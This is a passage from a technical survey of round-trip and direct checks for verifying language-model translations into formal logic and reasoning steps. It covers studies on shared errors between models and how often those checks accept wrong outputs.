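In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) ran round trips between English and the languages of four proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. They recorded only whether the proof assistant accepted the formal statement at each end as well formed, not whether the two statements meant the same thing. In a separate test, they translated statements from other proof assistants into Lean and compared the results with reference versions. They established that 174 of the 322 translations Lean accepted (54.0%) were equivalent to the reference. Their search for equivalence proofs was incomplete, so some of the rest may also have been equivalent.

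### Repairing translations of Texas law

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to translate 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. They prepared a fixed vocabulary for each set so that Z3 could compare the first and second formulas directly.

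When the formulas differed, a model examined the original rule, the first formula, the back-translation and the second formula. It went through the three translations in order and named the first one that had changed the meaning. The system then redid that translation with an explanation of the problem, regenerated everything after it and compared the formulas again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues compared this with redoing a randomly chosen translation and with starting over from the original rule. These are the shares of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent:

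| Rules | Model | No repair | Random translation | Start over | Diagnosed translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 did worse with diagnosis than when it started over, because it nearly always placed the fault in the first translation. It did this largely because it was instructed to examine the translations in order. Without that instruction, the share of first diagnoses that placed the fault in the first translation fell from 84% to 9% on the traffic rules. When Claude made the diagnoses for GPT-5.2, agreement rose to 90.7% on traffic rules and 94.7% on wildlife rules.

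Repairs can increase agreement between the two formulas without improving the first, which is the only one anyone would use. Claude blamed the last translation in 55% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 60% on wildlife rules, and redoing that translation changes only the second formula. Redoing the back-translation also leaves the first formula unchanged. Together, these two kinds of repair made up about three quarters of the repairs on traffic rules and two thirds of those on wildlife rules. They are useful when the check has mistakenly rejected a correct first formula, but they also help incorrect ones pass.

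A small study suggests that most rejections were mistakes. One of the researchers, without seeing the check's verdicts, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed the check, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong. Errors were more common among the failed formulas, but with so few formulas, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

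Amrollahi and colleagues also used an entailment model to compare the original rules with their back-translations, and counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory. Before any repair, 24.1% of the rules that failed the formula comparison had drifted, compared with 15.1% of those that passed. Keeping only the rules that passed would have raised the share without drift from 81% to 85%, but would have discarded 43% of the rules. After repair by diagnosis, rules that failed had drifted about twice as often as rules that passed. These figures are rough because the entailment model makes mistakes on legal language.

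The process can settle on what the researchers call a "semantically different fixed point", where the two formulas agree but neither matches the rule. For example, if the first translation dropped a condition, the back-translation and the second formula would lack it too. Other errors made the formulas keep disagreeing. Rules with exceptions were a common case, because the back-translation restated the exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

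### Comparing clause by clause

A comparison of the two English texts can look for missing or added conditions instead of measuring how similar the wording is. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that does this for descriptions of what Java code should do. A language model writes five candidate formulas and describes each in English. A model then checks whether every clause of the original has a counterpart in the description, and vice versa, and gives a score from −1 (a serious contradiction) to 1 (a perfect match). Monty averages eight such scores and discards candidates whose average is below 0.6.

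One description stated that after an item is inserted at a valid position in a list, that position holds the item. One candidate formula covered only positions before the end of the existing list, although inserting at the end is also valid. This restriction appeared in the back-translation, and the candidate scored 0.525. Another candidate could crash on an empty value but scored a perfect 1, because the flaw did not appear in its back-translation. Monty caught this flaw by running the code on test inputs.

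On the main set of 416 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first formula was right 75.0% of the time. Monty returned a formula for only about 83% of the tasks, but 91.6% of those formulas were right. Stronger models gained less on a subset of 96 tasks, where the share of returned formulas that were right rose from 88.5% to 95.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% with Claude Opus 4.8.

These gains come from the whole system, including the tests and the choice among five candidates. The clause comparison was weak by itself. Across all the datasets, it scored a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model whether the original and the back-translation were equivalent did worse, at 61%, as did a direct judge, which compares the original with the formula itself, at 62%. Both *claimcheck* (2026) and an earlier system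 called Mathesis examine direct judging more closely.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) makes a similar comparison in English for rules about time, such as "the alarm must sound within five seconds". A model compares the logical structure, time limits, words like "always" and "until", and overall meaning of the original instruction with those of the back-translation.

### Testing the checks on known errors

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested several round-trip checks on formulas they knew to be right or wrong. They made the wrong formulas by changing one thing in each correct translation, for example by reversing an implication, adding or removing a "not", deleting a condition, or replacing "all" with "some". They used a solver to confirm that each edit changed the formula's meaning.

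The formulas came from three sets. ProofWriter has short artificial rules such as "If something is rough and blue then it is warm". PrOntoQA has simple statements about categories. Clark and Katz built the third set, LongFaithCheck, from longer sentences whose formulas contain 7 to 10 predicates (symbols for properties or relations). In total, the test used about 15,000 correct formulas and 50,000 wrong ones.

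They ran the checks with three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first figure in each cell below is the share of correct formulas that a check accepted, and the second is the share of wrong formulas that it rejected:

| Comparison | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with formula | 90.3% / 22.0% | 94.2% / 16.0% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| English, by word overlap | 27.7% / 82.7% | 40.7% / 87.3% | 33.3% / 76.2% |
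| English, by entailment both ways | 39.8% / 81.1% | 69.7% / 77.7% | 37.8% / 71.8% |
| English, clause by clause | 53.0% / 86.3% | 97.7% / 97.6% | 59.1% / 68.4% |

All figures are for Qwen, except those for the formula comparison on PrOntoQA and LongFaithCheck, which come from a majority vote of the three models. Qwen alone gave similar results on both.

On the two sets of short sentences, comparing formulas did little better than accepting every formula. On ProofWriter, 78% of the wrong formulas passed, so a correct formula was only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. On PrOntoQA the ratio was 1.1. The models handled these sentences well enough to translate a wrong formula accurately into English and then back into the same formula. They were also instructed not to repair the formula during back-translation, which is necessary for comparing the English but removes one way that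 comparing formulas could catch an error.

On the long sentences, the same check rejected almost every formula, accepting 9 of the 1,000 correct ones and 12 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The models could rarely translate such long formulas into English and back without changing them. Even when they translated the original English sentences directly, only 23.1% of their formulas were right. The result therefore depended on how well the models could translate, and hardly at all on whether the first formula was correct.

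The models that were better at reproducing correct formulas were also better at reproducing wrong ones, which fits this explanation. On ProofWriter, Qwen accepted the most correct formulas and rejected the fewest wrong ones. Phi accepted 88.1% of the correct formulas and rejected 31.9% of the wrong ones, while Mistral accepted 78.6% and rejected 46.6%. The models ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

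Comparing English clause by clause worked far better on PrOntoQA. With Qwen, balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures in the table, was 97.6%, where accepting everything would score 50%. A correct formula was about 40 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The other two models, Phi and Mistral, reached 85.3% and 79.5%. On ProofWriter, Qwen rejected nearly half of the correct formulas, and on the long sentences a correct formula was only about 1.9 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. So it matters where the comparison is made, but a model still has to read both sentences accurately.

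The baselines are adaptations of published methods, not exact copies. Monty, for example, repeats its clause comparison eight times and runs tests on the code. Clark and Katz also used models far weaker than the best of 2026. Stronger models would probably improve the English comparisons, because they should better distinguish a rule from its reverse. There is less reason to expect the formula comparison to improve, because a stronger model would accept more of the correct long formulas but also reproduce more of the wrong ones.

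### Errors that models actually make

A correct formula with one deliberate change is an unusually hard test because it is still a clear, well-formed statement. Clark and Katz also tested the checks on the three models' own translations. The formula comparison did much better on these, with a balanced accuracy of 86.0% on ProofWriter for the best model.

Most of this success seems to come from catching obvious errors. A simpler check, which accepts any formula with correct syntax and consistent use of symbols, scored 89.2% on ProofWriter. It also beat the formula comparison on the long sentences (77.9% to 58.3%) and on RuleTaker, another set of artificial rules (80.2% to 70.4%). The round trip did better only on PrOntoQA (72.2% to 58.0%). A fair test of a round trip on real translations should therefore remove the malformed formulas first.

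### A second translation without a language model

FOL-Proof, the system Clark and Katz propose, translates the original sentence a second time without a language model, instead of making a round trip. A large hand-written grammar of English supplies possible analyses of the sentence, fixed rules turn these into formulas, and Z3 compares each one with the model's formula. If any is equivalent, FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula. If none is equivalent and the search is complete, it rejects the formula. Otherwise, it gives no verdict.

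Using several analyses allows for ambiguity. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. No analysis of the original bus rule should produce the reversed formula, so that formula won't pass, however faithfully a model describes it.

FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every wrong one in the single-edit tests. On the models' own translations, it agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time on each of the four sets. Most disagreements involved readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. On PrOntoQA, for instance, FOL-Proof accepted 42 formulas that translated "As are not B" as "not all As are B" when the intended meaning was "no As are B".

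These results apply to narrow kinds of English. Clark and Katz prepared a profile for each benchmark, with rules for its vocabulary and its way of writing formulas. One profile treats "the cat" as the name of an individual, while another treats "cat" as a category. They developed the profiles with help from a language model and tested them partly on cases from the benchmarks, so the near-perfect scores show how FOL-Proof performs after such preparation. On ProofWriter, the test on the models' own translations covered only the 4,602 of 8,049 distinct sentences that FOL-Proof supports. FOL-Proof doesn't handle unrestricted relative clauses, words like "might" and "must", or pronouns that refer to earlier sentences.

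FOL-Proof can also help models correct the formulas it rejects. Clark and Katz gave models up to three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations of long sentences. Models told only that their formula was wrong produced an accepted one in 4.8% of cases, and a short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%. Supplying the closest formulas from the grammar raised it to 62.6%, though the models then had to do little more than copy one.

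Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to decide which translations to pass to a program that answers questions by logical deduction. Under a strict policy, the program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted the translation of the question and of every premise. All of its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker. When Clark and Katz filled the gaps with unverified translations, the program answered 89.8% of the ProofWriter questions, but 12% of its answers were wrong.

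## Mistakes that both directions share

FOL-Proof uses a grammar for its second translation, which is unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes. Most round-trip checks use a language model in both directions, so they also rely on the reverse pass being unlikely to undo errors made in the forward pass.

A round trip usually exposes a random slip, because only a second slip of exactly the right size would undo the first. But it can miss an error in two ways that Brislin described in human translators. The reverse pass may repeat the misunderstanding behind the error, so that the two mistakes cancel out, or it may correct the error without reporting it.

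### A misread discount

A jacket costs 60 and a shop takes 20% off, so the new price is 60 × 0.8 = 48. Suppose a model reads "20% off" as "subtract 20" and answers 40. The check hides the original price and has a model work it out from the 40. If that model reads the discount correctly, it calculates 40 / 0.8 = 50, which doesn't match 60, so the check rejects the answer. If it makes the same misreading, it adds 20 to 40 and gets 60, so the check accepts the wrong answer.

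Hiding the 20% discount instead of the price of 60 doesn't expose the mistake. A drop from 60 to 40 is a 33% discount, but a model that treats the percentage as an amount to subtract calculates 60 − 40 = 20 and recovers the 20. It would also reject the right answer, 48, when the price is hidden, because 48 + 20 is 68, not 60. If some forward solutions had reached 48 and others 40, the backward votes would favour 40.

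Other mistakes about percentages do not cancel out. A model might take 20% off correctly but then reverse it by adding 20%, which turns 48 into 57.6 instead of 60 and causes a false rejection. The misreading is more dangerous because the model applies the same wrong rule in both directions. The check makes this more likely because it hides only one number and leaves the misread phrase in the question.

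### Bad translations that come back perfect

Machine translation has the longest record of such failures. In 2005, Somers put "tit for tat" through a free online system and got "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese. The system translated this back into a perfect "tit for tat". Somers explains that when systems of that time could not analyse a phrase, they translated it word by word, and doing the same in reverse restored most of the original words. This is closer to a repeated mistake than to a repair, because the system apparently mismatched the same words in both directions.

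Somers also used five systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translate them back. The forward translations' scores on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, had almost no correlation with the round trips' scores (−0.04). On a second measure the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. Both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, so Somers left open whether human ratings would have given a different result.

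*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) replaced word overlap with measures of meaning and found that round trips could then indicate translation quality. According to a summary by Oksanen (2026) in *INVAR-Agri*, the scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

Newer results show the same strength for whole systems. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had six versions of open models translate English texts into seven languages and back, and a language model graded the results. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings of the same models, which, with six models and no ties, means that only one pair of neighbours had swapped places. The researchers also tested idioms and other classic problems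 for round trips, and found that stronger models often carried awkward wording back into English instead of smoothing it over, because they followed the instruction to translate faithfully.

A ranking of models averages over many texts, so a few errors repaired on the way back do little harm. A filter accepts or rejects each reasoning step individually, so even one error repaired this way means accepting a faulty step.

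Oksanen provides the clearest evidence of silent repair. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and used a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to translate the text back into English. In one Estonian sentence, the planted error weakened "must" to "should" in "Used oil must be collected and disposed of". Excluding deleted conditions, which the automatic scoring could not judge reliably, the back-translations initially revealed 87% of the planted errors. Oksanen then fine-tuned the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Standard measures of translation quality rose, but the share of errors revealed fell to 67% overall and from 94% to 30% for weakened obligations. The Estonian sentence now came back with "must", which hid the planted error.

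The training data explains much of this. In 40% of cases where the English manuals contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful translation of the other language had none, often for reasons of style. The model therefore learned to write "must" in English instructions regardless of what the other language contained. In text unlike the training manuals, it still hid 37% to 49% of the weakened obligations, compared with 3% without fine-tuning, so it had not only memorized sentences.

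A reverse model for reasoning steps could learn the same tendency. The abductive model in the 2022 filter learned from the same collection of proofs that it later helped check, so it could supply a familiar premise after a bad step as easily as after a good one. Hiding the original from the reverse pass prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent this kind of guess.

Explicit instructions don't fully solve the problem either. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had GPT-5.5 translate English versions of Buddhist scriptures back into Pali, their original language, and told it not to reconstruct text it had not seen. A panel of models judged 207 of the 3,000 translations in the sample to have major errors. The fifth of the sample with the worst round-trip scores contained 67.1% of these, compared with the 20% expected by chance.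 The round trip therefore helped find errors, but about a third of the translations with major errors were outside that fifth. Metzger compared the Pali texts by their wording, which may account for some of the misses.

Back-translation has also had mixed results with human users. In studies that Oksanen reviews, it helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality scores did, but in an experiment with 52 users it raised their confidence without improving their translations.

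### What shared errors cost

A small model shows how much damage a modest number of such errors can do. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose half of all steps are valid, and a valid step passes a check with probability 0.8. An invalid step passes with probability 0.2, unless it contains an error that the reverse pass repeats or repairs, in which case it always passes. For simplicity, call both kinds shared errors, and let q be the proportion of invalid steps that contain one. If a step has to pass n checks that are otherwise independent, the valid share of accepted steps is

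0.8^n / (0.8^n + q + (1 − q) × 0.2^n)

The table compares the results when no errors are shared with those when a fifth of invalid steps contain shared errors:

| Checks | Valid steps kept | Valid share, no shared errors | Valid share, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 2 | 64% | 94% | 73% |
| 3 | 51% | 98% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.9% | 62% |

Suppose 500 of 1,000 steps are invalid, and 100 of those invalid steps contain shared errors. One check accepts 400 valid steps and 180 invalid ones. Three checks accept 256 valid steps and 103 invalid ones, 100 of which contain shared errors. Further checks catch almost no more invalid steps but still reject valid ones, so five checks do worse than one.

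The loss of valid steps also grows quickly as checks are added. A proof that needs four particular steps has a 41% chance of passing with one check per step, but a 7% chance with three.

Two of these assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Some valid steps fail for lasting reasons, such as lost information, so those that pass one check are more likely to pass the next. If the same fifth of valid steps failed every time, three checks would still keep 80% of them, and the valid share would be about 79%. Shared errors may also fail some checks. If they passed only as often as valid steps, three checks would raise the valid share to 82%, but no number of checks could raise it above 83%.

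### Errors that a model repeats

Repeating a check with the same model helps only if the model's errors vary between runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors stay the same. They gave models science and trivia questions, recorded each model's default answer, and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the wrong default answer.

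Among the models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones as the smaller models, or slightly more. Resampling can therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The exact numbers depend on the sampling, which used only moderate randomness and so made repetition more likely.

Methods that look for disagreement among samples failed on self-consistent errors. With Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, one such method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent. When they were self-consistent, this fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

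A second model may help catch these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. The overlap that matters for a check is probably higher, because an error counted only if Llama made the same mistake in every sample, and a single matching mistake can be enough for a false acceptance. Llama was also much larger than Qwen.

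### Errors that different models share

Larger comparisons found more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

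Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to checking a reasoning step. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

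k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models like them could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of those pairs they all gave the same wrong label. Some of these errors are debatable, because the reference labels came from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed. But the models were worth only about 2.5 votes on a test of abductive reasoning too.

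Mathematics problems have less debatable answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 is a small number and a few of the reference answers could be wrong. Two models may therefore seem fairly independent on average and still share some problems that neither can solve.

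Choosing models from different families usually reduces the overlap, but often only slightly. Besides Chen, three studies measured this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether 15 open models could tell true claims from false ones, partly by reading the models' internal activations. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two responses is better. These are the average correlations between the errors of two models:

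| Study | Same family or provider | Different families or providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal activations | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, strongest models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

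### Choosing a model for the reverse pass

A lower correlation may not prevent many false acceptances. Gorbett and colleagues consider two models that accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the two models would both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that overlap would be 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it to 8.2%, but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

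Using models from different families made just as little measured difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the two models come from the same family.

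*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports this with a smaller experiment. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when one model tended not to commit to a verdict and the other usually did.

Models of very different strength may share fewer errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between one of the strongest models and an open-weight model was 0.07. But a weaker model will probably fail to recover the premises of more valid steps. Tan and colleagues added information from a second model's internal states to a detector of self-consistent errors. They found that stronger second models helped more, and that size mattered more than model family. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector's score for Qwen2.5-7B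 rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a small Llama model, 0.869 with a large Qwen model and 0.879 with a large Llama model.

These studies measure how much models' errors overlap when they answer the same question, but in a reverse pass the model answers a different one. Calculation errors are therefore probably less likely to go undetected in a round trip than the correlations suggest. Misreadings may be just as likely to go undetected as the correlations suggest, because the reverse pass often contains the misread phrase.

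Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The test gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. For the models' written answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. A test of this kind would miss the misread discount, because 60 − 20 = 40 and 40 + 20 = 60 are consistent with each other.

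A second model is therefore most likely to catch misreadings that only the first makes. Someone choosing a second model could plant known errors in a sample of steps and count how many pass the round trip with each candidate. No choice of model will help with the converse error about rain, or with a wrong formula that comes back unchanged, because the reverse pass makes no mistake in those cases.

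## Round-trip checks compared with judging a step directly

A simpler test for the converse error about rain is to show a model the rule, the fact that the street is wet and the conclusion that it rained, and ask whether the conclusion follows. This direct check tests whether the premises entail the conclusion, as validity requires, and it needs one call instead of two or more. The argument for a round trip is that seeing the conclusion may sway a direct judge. The models tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues, for example, accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. A round trip is therefore worth the extra calls only if it catches enough of the mistakes that direct judges make.

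### Checking steps against their cited premises

Natural Program, from 2023, is an early direct method. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues first asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether whole chains of reasoning were correct, using 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six sets of problems. Without worked examples, ChatGPT accepted at least 96% of the valid chains in every set but rejected only 2% to 6% of the flawed ones. The researchers suspected that most statements in a chain are irrelevant to any one step and distract the model.

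In Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in the question and its own steps, and before each step it lists the statements that step relies on. If Leo's age and the age difference are statements 1 and 2, the step "Mia is 13" cites 1 and 2. In a second call, the model sees only the cited statements and the step, and judges whether the reasoning is correct. This exposes steps that use information missing from their citations, though the check allows common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. The check depends entirely on the model's judgment because no other software is involved.

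The check also depends on complete citations. Ansari and Liza used a solver to test 1,305 human-written steps and found that 230 did not follow from the premises their writers had cited, though 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises. One writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to two assemblies, but cited only the premise about the memberships and not the one describing the man as a German politician. A judge that receives only the cited premises should reject such a step, even though its conclusion follows from the full set.

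*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judging model with a program. The system solves logic puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, and the program keeps a table of the values still open for each person. It rejects claims that contradict the table and fills in what follows from the accepted claims. For example, once it accepts that Alice has the cat, it rules out the cat for everyone else. But the program checks only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones, not whether it follows from the clues. Every value is open at the start, so any properly formatted first claim passes, even one that contradicts a clue.

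SymStep solved 12 of 14 puzzles with Claude Haiku, and all 14 when the program also gave hints pointing the model to the entry with the fewest options left. The checking contributed little. In three runs of each of six puzzles, the model solved all of them with hints alone and 72% with error reports alone. It rarely contradicted itself and mostly failed by getting stuck.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between software and a model. A model translates the chain into a small formal language in which every step lists its premises. Software then runs the calculations, checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any constraints written as expressions, such as that a robot must not enter a certain square. A model judges whether each deduction follows from its premises by the stated rule, whether each assumption fits the problem, and whether the final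 conclusion follows.

How much the software can do depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations in competition mathematics, but only 2.8% in puzzles about family relationships. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the software with model judgments, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the competition problems and from 69.4% to 67.9% on the family puzzles. The first drop amounts to two problems out of 30. The model still has to judge deductions in ordinary language, as it does in BiVerify's forward check.

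When VeryTrace was used alone to check solutions to grade-school problems, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. A correct solution was therefore about nine times as likely to pass as a flawed one. The same ratio was about 3.9 for the 2022 round-trip filter, but that filter checked single steps with much older models, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

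### Finding the first wrong step

The grade-school solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark with mathematical problems up to olympiad level. A checker has to find the earliest wrong step in a solution or declare the whole solution correct. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends this task to logic and four sciences. It requires only the earliest error because once a step relies on a wrong result, it is hard to tell whether that step is itself flawed. Distinguishing valid steps from sound ones helps here, because a step that correctly adds 2 to a wrong total is valid but not sound. According to *GPRM* (2026), a checker on PRMBench has to find all the wrong steps as well as the first.

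ProcessBench results are usually reported as F1, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) defines these as the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the error at exactly the right step. The harmonic mean penalizes a checker that accepts nearly everything. For example, ChatGPT in 2023 typically scored 98% on valid chains and 4% on flawed ones, in a task that did not require locating the error. Those scores average 51%, but their harmonic mean is only 8%.

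Some checkers are process reward models, which are trained to score each step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall result on ProcessBench came from a model trained on a large additional set of step labels, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the study that introduced ProcessBench, several process reward models generalized poorly to harder problems.

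General-purpose models also miss many errors. In Chi and Wang's test with planted errors, GPT-5 missed many and Gemini 3.1 missed fewer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) leaves out ProcessBench because newer benchmarks use longer solutions. It mainly uses Hard2Verify, where people labelled about four of every nine steps as wrong.

Direct judging therefore leaves room for improvement. The clearest tests of whether round-trip checks can do better come from the related task of checking whether a formal statement means the same as a text in ordinary language.

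### A comparison that the round trip lost

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates problems from China's university entrance exam into Lean and then proves them. The paper compares three ways of checking the translations, all using DeepSeek-V3, and scores each one against human labels. The direct judge received the problem and the Lean statement, with instructions to match them component by component and think step by step. The round trip translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem. The third check, LeanScorer, is a more structured direct judge. It lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, rates how well the Lean statement expresses each one, and rejects the statement if any of them has a major mismatch.

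In the table, precision is the share of accepted statements that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the check accepted. The last two columns use these figures to show what each check would accept from a set containing 100 faithful statements.

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faithful accepted | Unfaithful accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 100 | 37 |
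| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 50 | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 89 | 6 |

The round trip lost because it rejected half of the faithful statements. It accepted far fewer unfaithful ones than the direct judge did, so someone who needed to trust the accepted statements would still have preferred it. (One sentence in the paper attributes the low recall to missed inconsistencies, which would reverse this reading. But Yu and colleagues later use "false positives" for bad statements that passed, which fits the table.)

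LeanScorer accepted almost as few unfaithful statements as the round trip, rejected far fewer faithful ones, and needed no reverse pass. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) also found that LeanScorer agreed with human labels better than a plain judge using the same model did. However, LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements whose goal was simply "True", because all the problem's conditions and conclusions still appeared somewhere in the statement.

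### A comparison that the round trip won

The tool in *claimcheck* checks whether a formal specification guarantees what its author asked for. In one example, the author wants a program that removes the first element of a list, but the specification describes a list without its last element. A program can satisfy this specification, and a verifier will accept it. All 182 wrong specifications in the test's Dafny section passed verification.

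The tool uses two models. The first receives the specification but not the author's requirement, and describes in English what the specification guarantees. Here it reported that the result contains all elements except the last. The second model compares this description with the requirement, without receiving the specification, and detects that the wrong element was removed. The first model isn't given the requirement because a model that has just read "remove the first element" tends to interpret the specification that way. Brislin's second translator worked without the original for a similar reason.

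The researchers tested this on 3,234 items in four formal languages: Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the wrong items by altering correct ones, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. A judge could score well on such items just by noticing signs of editing, so the researchers also edited correct items without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation or merging two conditions. These controls make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful items. Software proved each control equivalent to its original in Dafny and Lean, and a general logical argument for each type of edit covered Isabelle and Rocq.

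Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Sonnet also judged each item directly, seeing both the requirement and the specification. A second version of this direct judge received the round-trip judge's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The scores below are macro recall, the average of the share of faithful items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

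| Check | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Round trip | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Round trip, judge also sees the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| The same without the back-translation | 82.0% | 81.9% | 77.5% | 86.7% |

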